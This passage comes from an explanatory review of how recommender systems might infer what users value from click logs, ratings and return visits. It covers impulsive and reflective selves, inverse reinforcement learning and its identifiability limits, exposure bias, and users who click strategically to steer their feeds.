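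The errors in the two lists were very high when the decay rates were equal, and shrank as the rates moved apart. When the rates were far enough apart, recommending by estimated utility gave the simulated user the highest utility possible. Recommending by the sum of the two lists, a proxy for engagement, gave almost half as much when utility and moreishness were even slightly opposed.

These tests show that the statistics work if the model is right. They can't show that slow-fading visits are the satisfying ones, because the researchers assumed it. The tests also leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their experience has been. Someone who has opened the same app every night for a year and wishes they hadn't would show a lasting pull. The method would probably count that pull as utility, so it could misclassify the most serious kind of compulsion as satisfaction.

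The opposite mistake is also possible. A person who finds a good plumber through an app may not need it again for years. In this model a visit can never make the next one less likely, so the model cannot represent someone who leaves because they got what they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues reply that other research has found a positive correlation between utility and retention, and they expect return visits to track utility better than engagement does on average, even if the model is only roughly right. That seems reasonable for detecting clickbait, which people tire of, but much less so for identifying the users who most need help.

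### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, add evidence of another kind, namely what people say about an item after they have finished it. They give each item two scores for each user. *Enrichment*, e, is the value the user gets from it, and *temptation*, t, is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

c × e + (1 − c) × t,

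and later gives it a rating that depends on

f × e + (1 − f) × t.

The key assumption is that f is larger than c, because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still affect ratings, as long as it affects them less than it affects choices.

Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, which are typical values in their simulations, and a documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. Then

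0.25e + 0.75t = 3.5

0.75e + 0.25t = 6.5,

and the only solution is e = 8 and t = 2. The anchor method also solved for value with a pair of equations, but it relied on a single button. Here everything depends on the difference between c and f. If people were just as impulsive when they rated as when they chose, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and ratings would add nothing.

Knowing an item's enrichment isn't enough to make good recommendations, because people don't always watch what is good for them. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, in the days when it posted DVDs, and sent it back unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user might do. Suppose the alternative has a choice score of 5, and the platform can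 suggest one of three things:

| Suggestion | e | t | Choice score | Enrichment if the alternative is doomscrolling (e = 1) | Enrichment if the alternative is studying (e = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |

The user ignores the documentary whenever it is suggested. If they would otherwise be doomscrolling, the platform should suggest the science show, which is tempting enough to watch and much better for them. If they would otherwise be studying for an exam, it should suggest the documentary so that they keep studying. Adding gossip to either list would do harm because the user would pick it, whereas ordinary recommenders are designed on the assumption that an extra option can't hurt because people can always ignore it.

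Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best strategy is to suggest whatever gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round, allowing for the chance that the user does something else. In practice, a platform has to estimate all the scores and ask users how worthwhile their time elsewhere is. Most platforms would not welcome some of the answers.

Anwar and colleagues then turned to MovieLens, which has 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The site collects ratings and doesn't show films, so the data don't include the options people chose from, and the researchers had to simulate them. They sampled 25 ratings per user, treated each rated film as one the user had chosen, and generated the list that a ratings-based recommender would have offered at the time. If the film wasn't among those they had sampled, they counted it as an outside option. They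 also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment alone (f = 1).

They fitted their model to these data, treated the estimates as true and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. Their method gave the simulated users more enrichment than a recommender based on ratings or one based on clicks. This result was almost certain, because they had already proved that their strategy is best for users who behave as the model describes, and the simulated users did. The estimates of temptation are also doubtful, because they come from comparing films people rated with lists those people never saw. The exercise shows that researchers can fit the model to real ratings, but not that real viewers would be better off.

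Two studies provide some independent evidence that people's plans and choices differ in the way the model requires. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, which found that customers didn't watch films in the order they had queued them. Brown cites an experiment in which most participants chose binding limits on their own screen time. Neither finding shows that a rating reveals lasting value, which is the assumption that matters most here.

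Anwar and colleagues say the model applies more to YouTube and Netflix, where people decide what to watch, than to feeds such as Instagram's, where people have usually seen a post before they could choose not to. Such feeds are the services people worry about most, and few of their users rate individual posts either.

### Simulated habits

Researchers have divided the user in other ways too. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective system decides whether to engage with something, and the impulsive system decides for how long. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, borrow a distinction from neuroscience between a habitual system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding before, and a goal-directed one, which works out where an action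 will lead. Their simulated user values an action at

β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

Suppose habit puts scrolling at +3, planning puts it at −2, and both put stopping at 0. A user with β = 0.5 values scrolling at +0.5 and tends to carry on, while a user with β = 0.7 values it at −0.5 and tends to stop. The two users have the same information and goals, and differ only in the balance between the two systems.

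Livella and colleagues simulated several types of user, with 200 runs of 100,000 steps for each. Some users found most content addictive, some found little of it addictive, and others were in between. When the recommender optimised only for engagement, most users in the first group ended up choosing short-term rewards far too often, which the researchers classify as addiction. Users in the second group gradually left the platform.

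Livella and colleagues then paired an engagement-seeking module with one that earns a reward when users avoid content and a penalty when they stay too long. Addiction fell, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into a balance of social media and other activities, and they report that engagement didn't fall.

This recommender treats a long session as a bad sign, just as an engagement-maximiser treats it as a good one, without inferring why the user stayed. That is correct in the simulation because the designers made prolonged use lead to harm. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a 6-item session may mean that the user is hooked or that the content has improved, and a penalty on long sessions would discourage both. The penalty might be a sensible precaution for people who have asked for help with their habits,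 but it doesn't identify which users are hooked.

### Is the reflective self always right?

Except for Livella and colleagues' recommender, which measures only how long people stay, these methods are meant to infer the reflective self's preferences and serve them. Kleinberg and colleagues choose at the outset to treat those preferences as the user's "actual" ones.

Lyngs and colleagues dispute that choice through an invented argument between executives at a technology company. The user researcher proposes to minimise regret by having people review a timeline of what they did and rate how well it matched their ideal self. The libertarian objects that people sometimes just want to indulge, and questions the company's right to decide which of a person's desires should win. The ethicist worries that someone who regrets how they spent an evening might have regretted the alternative even more,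 and that someone with no regrets may not know what they missed.

Regret also changes with time. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over vice, such as work over pleasure, as the years pass. Guilt about indulgence fades, while the wistful feeling of having missed out grows. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) describes some of the results. Students said they had relaxed too much over a recent winter break but studied and worked too much over the previous year's. People recalling a choice between work and pleasure were more likely to regret choosing pleasure if they had made the choice in the past week, and work if they had made it more than five years ago.

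A platform that surveys people right after a session would therefore hear a lot about guilt and little about missed pleasure. Asking may also affect what people do next. A related paper by Keinan and Kivetz, also called *Repenting Hyperopia*, reports that thinking about short-term regret led people to choose virtue, while thinking about long-term regret led them to indulge.

This is good evidence that people can later change the judgement they make on the day, but weaker evidence in favour of scrolling. The students wished they had made more of their holidays, but few people seem likely to wish in five years' time that they had watched more short videos. For someone who scrolls instead of seeing friends, the missed pleasure is the evening with friends, so long-term regret would count against the app.

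A person's behaviour can also reveal something that reflection has missed. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. A recommender that deferred to what she then believed about herself might never have shown her these. But people can misread recommendations when they don't know the reasons behind them. Brown imagines a man who takes the LGBTQ+ posts in his feed as a sign that he behaves like other members of that community, when he may be seeing them because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood where many of them live.

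Economists have a similar debate about *preference purification*, which means working out what people would want if they were free of bias and lapses of self-control. Critics object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside every person, for which psychology offers no evidence. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* replies that purification needs no such agent because it can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. On that view, a user who wants to sleep more, knows that late-night videos prevent it and keeps watching them has conflicting attitudes, regardless of which self we consider real. But the conflict alone doesn't settle whether the user should give up the videos or stop worrying about sleep.

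Anwar and colleagues accept that a designer has to choose which self to serve, and suggest letting users decide at the start between the proposed recommender and one that maximises engagement. They predict that users would always pick the proposed one, because it serves the goals of the self making the choice. That may be true of someone filling in a settings page, but the same person might choose differently if asked at midnight, halfway through a video.

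## What does each method assume, and what if the assumption is false?

A log records what users did, but not why. To infer why, the methods described so far rely on assumptions about how people choose.

| Method | Who is choosing | How well | How far ahead | From which options | What ties the result to user value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted engagement | Nobody: the score predicts actions without modelling a chooser | Not modelled | Not modelled | Whatever the feed shows | The weights that engineers pick |
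| Inverse reinforcement learning | One self with a stable reward | Better actions more often, by the softmax formula | As far as the discount factor implies | The actions in the log | The belief that people's choices pursue what they value |
| Anchor method | Someone who either values an item or doesn't | Imperfectly, but nobody presses "See less often" on an item they value | Not modelled | Possible reactions to one item | The "See less often" button |
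| Return visits | An impulsive self and a reflective self | Both selves affect when the user returns | No planning, but each visit affects later ones | Items that don't depend on earlier visits | The belief that the pull of utility fades more slowly than that of moreishness |
| Choices plus ratings | One person torn between enrichment and temptation | Temptation affects choices more than ratings | One choice at a time | The suggestions and a known alternative | The belief that ratings reflect enrichment better than choices do |

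In every row, the designer supplies the last entry, and behavioural data alone can't confirm it.

Some false assumptions are easy to notice. Milli and colleagues knew that their first model of Twitter notifications was wrong because it produced a negative probability. A false assumption in the ratings method would not produce such an obvious error. In the earlier example, the documentary had an enrichment of 8 and the celebrity gossip had 2. If people are more impulsive when they rate than the researchers assume (f = 0.5 instead of 0.75), the same equations give 5.75 and 4.25. The documentary still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 6 to 1.5.

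Inverse reinforcement learning is the method whose failures researchers have studied most closely, partly because economists ran into the same problems first.

### More rewards than click rates

Economists use the term *dynamic discrete choice* for repeated decisions that people make while considering the future. Their standard model, mentioned earlier, predicts the same clicks as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact conditions: the hidden bonuses must average zero and have the same scale as the entropy bonus. The economists' negative results therefore apply to recommenders too.

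If a log distinguishes 1,000 situations and users can click or skip in each, it yields 1,000 click rates. That is fewer than the number of unknowns, which include 2,000 rewards, the discount factor, and users' beliefs about where each action leads. Researchers usually reduce the number of unknowns by treating the reward of one action in each situation as known, as the earlier examples did by setting the reward of skipping to zero.

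A session of two clips shows how much depends on what happens later. Suppose a user clicks on the first clip 80% of the time, so the gap in Q is 1.39. After a click, the app offers a second clip that the user clicks on 90% of the time, and after a skip, it offers a duller one that they click on 26% of the time.

If skipping is worth zero, the value of reaching the second clip is minus the logarithm of the chance of skipping it. This value is 2.3 after a click on the first clip and 0.3 after a skip, so clicking raises the value of the later feed by 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward of clicking on the first clip is 1.39 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.41 relative to skipping it, so the user apparently puts up with that clip to get to the next one.

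Suppose another session differs only in its second half. Clicking leads to a clip that the user clicks on 50% of the time, and skipping leads to one that they click on about 82% of the time. Clicking now makes the later feed worse by about 1 unit, so the inferred gap is 1.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.29. The user clicks on the first clip equally often in both sessions, but the inferred rewards imply that they dislike it in the earlier session and enjoy it in this one.

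Both conclusions assume that skipping has a reward of zero. In the first session, the second clip might play automatically after a click and be a nuisance to stop, so that skipping it has a reward of −2. Reaching it would then have no advantage, and the first clip's reward gap would be 1.39 instead of −0.41, even though every click rate stayed the same. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. In their extreme example, the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often people take it, which fits any behaviour exactly but only restates the click rates.

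### How far ahead do users look?

The examples also took the discount factor as given. Other values change the result a great deal:

| Discount factor | Reward gap if clicking makes the later feed better by 2 | Reward gap if it makes the later feed worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.89 |
| 0.9 | −0.41 | 2.29 |

In the middle column, the sign changes at a discount factor of about 0.69. The click rates give no reason to prefer one row to another. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can account for the same choices if the rewards are adjusted to match. Researchers usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95, often without much economic justification. Estimates also vary a lot between populations and kinds of decision, so a number from a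 study of car buyers may be useless for people scrolling through a feed.

Abbring and Daljord's remedy is to find something that changes what people expect to get later without changing what they get now. One study they cite uses the expected quality of future releases for a games console, which affects whether people buy the console today. A video app could run a similar experiment by truthfully telling some users that a better clip will follow if they watch the current one. Suppose the promise raises the value of what follows a click by 1 unit. If the click rate then rises from 80% to 91%, the discount factor is about 0.9, and if it rises only to 84%, the discount factor is about 0.3.

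In longer sequences of choices, this approach usually narrows the discount factor to a few possible values instead of one. But another advantage is that the data can contradict it. Without a restriction like this, the model can fit any set of choices, so a good fit is no evidence that the model describes people's behavior correctly.

The problem is harder if users are impatient in a way they would like to overrule. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) uses a model in which δ is the usual discount for each step and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Suppose one user has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and another has β = 1 and δ = 0.54. Both value a reward at the next step at 54% of what it would be worth now. The first user cares much more about the more distant future, and might want a screen-time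 limit to keep tonight's impatience in check. The second is short-sighted but has no wish to overrule their own choices.

A platform would like to estimate β and δ separately, but Abbring and colleagues find that the data usually determine their product far more precisely than either number. They suggest looking instead for people who reverse their plans as the moment approaches, or who choose to restrict their own future options. Their model also assumes that people correctly foresee their own impatience, so it excludes anyone who plans to spend five minutes on an app and unexpectedly spends an hour.

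Engineers may also have practical reasons to use a discount factor that differs from the user's. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, when data are limited, a shorter horizon helps the learned reward generalise to new situations. The reward is then inferred as if the user looked less far ahead than they really do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies how to learn the reward and the discount factors together, from people who want the same thing but look ahead by different amounts. Simple versions of this approach can wrongly give several people the same discount factor. The assumption that everyone shares one reward is also hard to accept for a personalised feed, which exists because people want different things.

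### What happens when the feed changes

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Take any reward r that fits a user's behaviour, and any function h that assigns a number to each situation. The new reward

r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

fits equally well. Over a whole session, each h that one step adds is taken away at the next, so all that remains is a constant that depends on where the session started. Every reward of this form therefore agrees about which habits of clicking and skipping would serve the user best in the present feed.

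But a company that infers users' rewards normally wants to change the feed. A new ranking algorithm changes the user's environment, so rewards that predicted the same behavior in the old environment may predict different behavior in the new one. Suppose the app in the first two-clip session starts to choose the second clip at random, whatever the user did with the first. The company can't determine from the old log whether the user's discount factor is 0 or 0.9. If it is 0, the reward gap is 1.39 and the user will keep clicking 80% of the time. If it is 0.9, the gap is −0.41 and they will click only 40% of the time, because clicking no longer leads to a better second clip.

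Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. If the environment changes at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly will be as wrong as possible in the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This worst-case result shows that the old data can't rule out these rewards, but not that a particular method will choose one.

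Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward up to a constant, if the discount factor is known. Platforms test new versions of their feeds all the time, so they already have records of people in more than one environment, which could help identify those people's rewards.

However, the proof assumes that users know how each environment responds to them. A person who doesn't realise that the app has started choosing clips at random will keep clicking to get better clips, even though clicking no longer affects what they see. Researchers can sometimes do the reverse and infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust mention a study that did this for professional tennis players, since it is safe to assume that a server wants to win the game. Researchers can't make an equally safe assumption about what someone wants from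 Instagram.

### Does the user want this?

The methods so far assume that users try to get what they want and mostly succeed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases, habits and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

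In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. He could have wanted almost anything. He might have wanted to eat the chips, he might have wanted not to and reliably act against his own wishes, or he might have wanted nothing and eaten by reflex. Watching him at other parties wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same behaviour at every party.

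A preference for simple explanations would probably favour the three odd ones over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any complete explanation must reproduce the guest's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that only describes the behaviour. Each odd explanation adds just a line or two to that description. A realistic one is probably much longer, because it has to specify which biases the guest has, how strong they are and when they apply. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity also can't separate a realistic explanation from its mirror image, in which the guest wants the reverse and plans in reverse, because the mirror image needs only two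 extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are long but don't prove it, and their whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. They also don't think that inference is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for a minimal set of them.

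The designer of a recommender can rule out the mirror image, in which users hate everything they click on, without controversy. It is much harder to tell whether a user is satisfied or hooked, because both are plausible and, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed, can produce the same session lengths. Choosing the simpler model doesn't help here either. A model with one self has fewer parts than a model with two, so a designer who always chose the simpler one would always classify compulsion as satisfaction.

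### Which errors do little harm?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so researchers also need to know which errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate identify these errors for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

Assuming the wrong noise level does little harm when inferring one user's rewards, because it scales them all by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If a user's choices are twice as noisy as researchers assume, for example, an 80% click rate reflects a reward gap of 2.77 between clicking and skipping, not the 1.39 they infer. But the error can distort comparisons between users. Suppose two people both get 2 units more from clicking on a clip than from skipping it, but one chooses twice as noisily. They click 88% and 73% of the time, and a researcher who assumes the same noise for both will infer gaps of 2 and 1. A platform that adds up these inferred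 rewards across users would then give the noisier person half as much influence.

If researchers only want to know the user's best course of action, a close relative of the maximum-entropy model can get the exact odds of each choice wrong, as long as the user takes the best action more often than any other. That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a film, but it is false for someone who keeps scrolling most nights when they would be better off going to sleep. The model therefore fails in the cases that worry people most.

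A wrong assumption about the discount factor, or about how the feed responds to the user, is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, for some rewards, even the smallest error in either can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Small errors aren't always so harmful. In the first two-clip session, using a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.94 shifts the reward gap by only 0.02, because clicking changes the value of the later feed by only 2 units. But if one click could shape a person's recommendations for the next year, the difference in later value might be 200 units, and the same error would shift the gap by 2. Recommenders that learn quickly from each click may therefore be especially hard to study in this way.

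The original version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people always take the best action, and it tolerates no deviation from that assumption. Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should be cautious when using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people prefer. The results matter less if the aim is only to imitate behaviour, since a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour.

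### Options that users never had

People can only choose from the items they see, and on most platforms the recommender selects those items. If an app shows someone only celebrity gossip, their clicks may show how much they like gossip compared with closing the app, but not how they would feel about a documentary. This is *exposure bias*. Any score the model gives the documentary comes from its resemblance to other items or from how the software fills in missing values. Rawat and Rust describe the same weakness in IQ-Learn, which *MTRec* builds on: the data don't determine its values in situations that the observed users never reached.

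A worse error is to assume that people turned down things they never noticed. Suppose a page lists three clips that a user likes equally, and the user always clicks on one of them. The user always sees the first two but scrolls far enough to see the third only 25% of the time. The first clip then gets about 46% of the clicks and the third about 8%. A researcher who thinks the user saw all three will infer that the first clip's reward is 1.7 higher than the third's, though the true difference is zero. If the recommender responds by moving the third clip further down, and the user then sees it only 10% of the time, the inferred difference grows to 2.7.

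Click rates also depend on what the person could do outside the app. If a clip is worth 2 units to someone, they will click it about 80% of the time when the alternative is worth 0.6, and about 95% of the time when they are stuck on a train and the alternative is worth −1. A model that sets the alternative to zero and has no data about the train will assign the clip a higher value on the way to work.

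*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines wrong assumptions about which options a person was choosing from, in robots that learn from human demonstrations and corrections. The effect depends on the type of mistake. Some types neither help nor hurt on average, but others can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's summary of the paper. A feed could easily have the harmful kind, because the items that people miss are the ones the recommender already ranks low, rather than a random selection.

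Platforms can reduce the problem by recording what actually appeared on the screen and by showing some items at random, as Netflix does. Random items reduce engagement somewhat in the short run, and they can't reveal what people would have done outside the app.

### Tests on real behaviour

Most research in this field assumes that some reward explains what users do. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) tested whether such a reward exists, using data on about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. The test was based on *rational inattention*, a theory in which people choose well given what they have noticed, but noticing takes effort.

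The method treats the viewers of each of YouTube's 18 video categories as a single decision-maker. This decision-maker has an imperfect idea of whether a video is popular, defined as having more than 10,000 views after a day. It then responds in one of six ways, combining few or many comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes. To pass the test, viewers must have nothing to gain by consistently replacing one response with another, or by swapping the attention they give to one category with the attention they give to another.

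Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed. The other eight failed narrowly. When Hoiles and colleagues required the cost of attention to follow a standard formula from information theory, only two categories passed exactly. When they dropped the cost of attention, all 18 passed, but the model's predictions became less accurate. YouTube's viewers therefore appear more rational when the theory is less restrictive.

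The paper reports that the inferred rewards predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. But a prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the right answer on a six-step scale. Only 5 of the 18 predictions, or 28%, were exactly right. With hindsight, one could do better by always predicting many comments and a neutral balance for popular videos, and few comments and a positive balance for the rest. By the paper's figures, that would have been exactly right 13 times out of 18.

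Each decision-maker in this study is also a group of commenters that changes from video to video. The group can behave consistently even if its members don't. Consistent behavior also doesn't show that a person is satisfied, since someone who posts angry comments every night and regrets them every morning could easily pass the consistency test.

Other evidence suggests that the standard assumptions are wrong in their details. Abbring and Daljord cite a review finding that data often contradicted a constant discount factor and pointed to present bias instead. Skalse and Abate cite a comparison that found visible differences between human data and data generated by the usual models.

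Rawat and Rust describe a more encouraging example, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, who can quit at any point. Lee and colleagues assumed that quitting is worth zero, both at the time and afterwards, which let them separate the enjoyment of a chapter from the wish to find out what happens next. This is more believable than setting every skip in a feed to zero, because someone who abandons a story gets nothing more from it. They then used the inferred rewards to decide where to put paywalls, and concluded that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones. Better inference about readers served the platform's objective here, though readers also got some free chapters.

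### How much information would be enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that they don't need to recover the whole reward. In the first two-clip session, the reward gap is 1.39 minus twice the discount factor. If other evidence shows that the discount factor is at most 0.6, the gap is between 0.19 and 1.39, so the user likes the clip. Finding a range instead of a single value is called *partial identification*, and a range is often enough for a decision. If the discount factor could be as high as 0.9, the range includes zero and the decision has to wait.

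Some policies can be compared without knowing the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of how often people take each action gives the correct differences in value between policies, even though it is useless as an account of what people want. In the user-centric model, a policy is a way for the user to behave, so this method can show whether someone would do better by skipping more in the present feed. Finding out whether a new feed would suit them better may need further assumptions. Rawat and Rust quote earlier work on such questions that offers a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", because some predictions about new circumstances are correct whichever of the rewards that match the observed behavior is true.

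Another option is to build known biases into the model. Researchers have done this for present bias and attitudes to risk, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a more accurate model of human irrationality reduced errors in the inferred reward. This works for biases that psychologists have already measured. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies if the biases are learned from the same data as the reward, and attempts to learn them separately have run into practical difficulties.

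A small amount of explicit feedback may help more than either. Suppose a million logged sessions are equally consistent with 70% of users being glad they watched and with only 30% being glad. Another million sessions of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. But if researchers ask 20 randomly chosen users and 12 say they were glad, the odds of 70% over 30% rise by a factor of about 30. The survey also needs a normative assumption, that people's answers reflect what they value. That is easier to defend than the assumption that every click does, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

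## What if users adapt to the recommender, or are changed by it?

A survey can show what a click usually means, but only if clicks keep the same meaning. Many users know that their clicks train the feed. Someone who enjoys cat videos may skip one because they don't want fifty more, and the log will look as if they disliked it. The feed can also change people. After a month of cat videos, the same person may come to prefer them to everything else. Most of the methods described so far assume that people click according to their existing tastes rather than to steer the feed, and that the recommender doesn't change those tastes.

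### Do people click strategically?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether users adapt to the recommender, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the participant did, so only the instructions differed.

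At the start, half the participants read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information.

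People who had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had read about listening time rated 6.4. People given no information fell in between. A system that learned from ratings would have inferred that the first group had much stronger opinions about music, although all the groups heard songs from the same random selection.

The promise of recommendations also changed what people did. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked the other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment to teach the system faster.

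Participants may instead have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions never mentioned the other controls, and that reading about listening time made people rate fewer songs, though nobody had asked them to. But if people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of that, so part of the gap between 11.7 and 6.4 may be cooperation with the experiment. The effect of promising participants recommendations is better evidence for the researchers' account, though people who expect a personal result may also just pay closer attention.

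Afterwards, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied a lot between runs, so the figure is rough. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted to hear similar music. Another said they press "like" on things they don't enjoy on YouTube so that the algorithm can't pigeonhole them.

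When users adapt to the recommender, a platform's experiments are harder to interpret. If a new ranking gets more likes, users may prefer it, or they may be using more likes to try to correct it.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users won't behave strategically, because few will put much thought into it, and that those who do behave strategically will often be cooperative. Strategic behaviour can help both the user and the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos they would enjoy, because those clicks would mislead the platform about their tastes. Both end up better off than if the user had clicked honestly. But this benefit is specific to one algorithm. If the platform uses the same clicks to train a different one, it will wrongly learn that the user dislikes those comedies.

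Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle allow for this, but only if it models what users believe about the recommender. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to someone who thinks that clicking on it will make their later feed worse by 2. The gap in Q between clicking and skipping is then −1, and they click 27% of the time. A method that ignores the future infers a reward of −1. If clicking actually makes the later feed worse by only 0.5, a method that accounts for this true effect infers −0.5, which is still negative. To recover the true value of 1, the method would have to use the user's mistaken estimate of 2 instead.

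### When honest viewing is risky

People with unusual tastes may have the most reason to hide some of those tastes. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform whose goals are exactly those of its users. The platform shows each new user a mixture of content, observes what they watch, and then settles on one kind for them.

Their main example has a majority, a minority and something that both like. Say the majority loves football, the minority loves knitting, neither cares for the other's favourite, and both like comedy. If knitters have begun to skip comedy, the platform will treat anyone who has watched comedy but no knitting as a football fan, and will show them football from then on.

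A knitter who watches whatever they like enjoys the comedy, but may by chance watch some comedy and no knitting, and so be mistaken for a football fan. If they like 90% of the clips of each kind, the comedy is worth 0.3 to them during the trial period, and the risk is about 19%. Haupt and colleagues make the future count twice as much as the trial, so the right recommendation is worth 1.8, and the risk lowers the knitter's expected value by 0.19 × 1.8, or about 0.35. This is more than the comedy is worth, so the knitter does better to skip it. Football fans can still watch whatever they like, so comedy remains a sign of a football fan, and the next knitter has the same reason to skip it.

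Haupt and colleagues argue that minority users will also watch niche content they don't enjoy, to look more typical of their group. About 60% of the 100 American TikTok users they surveyed said they did something to shape their feeds. One described watching videos from the "correct" category to the end even when uninterested. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of things if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect recommendations.

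A platform could provide part of this automatically by ignoring comedy when it infers people's tastes, and by telling users so. Knitters could then watch comedy without affecting their recommendations, but the platform would have less evidence about their tastes. It could also assume that there are more knitters than the data suggest, but it would then show knitting to more football fans. In this example, the simplest solution is to show everybody comedy, because most people would enjoy it nearly as much as their favourite and nobody would have a reason to skip anything.

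The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform interprets what they watch. Real users have to guess, so some may be skipping comedy when doing so doesn't improve their recommendations.

### How far ahead must a user look?

Steering the recommender is harder when the platform's only goal is engagement. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out how patient a user has to be to succeed. It gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

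Suppose that a round of calm music is worth 10 to this listener and a round of the singer is worth 9, but that on impulse people listen to the singer for twice as long. If most other users want the singer, the service will suggest the singer by default. The listener can show that they are different by refusing a round, which costs them 9. The service then switches to calm music, and they gain 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, this is worthwhile if 10γ is more than 9. The paper expresses the same condition as a *horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the user takes into account. The horizon must be longer than

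value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer),

which is 10 rounds here. A listener with a shorter horizon will play the singer indefinitely, and the service will have no reason to suggest anything else.

A button for expressing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. With such a button costing 0.5 per press, the required horizons are:

| Value of the singer | Horizon without a button | Horizon with a button |
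|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |

The button helps because the listener no longer has to give up the singer completely to be recognised. They can press it and still play the singer about half the time. Pressing it without ever refusing the singer wouldn't change what an engagement-maximising service does, because the singer brings in twice as much listening time per round. Calm music becomes the better choice for the service only when the listener refuses the singer at least half the time.

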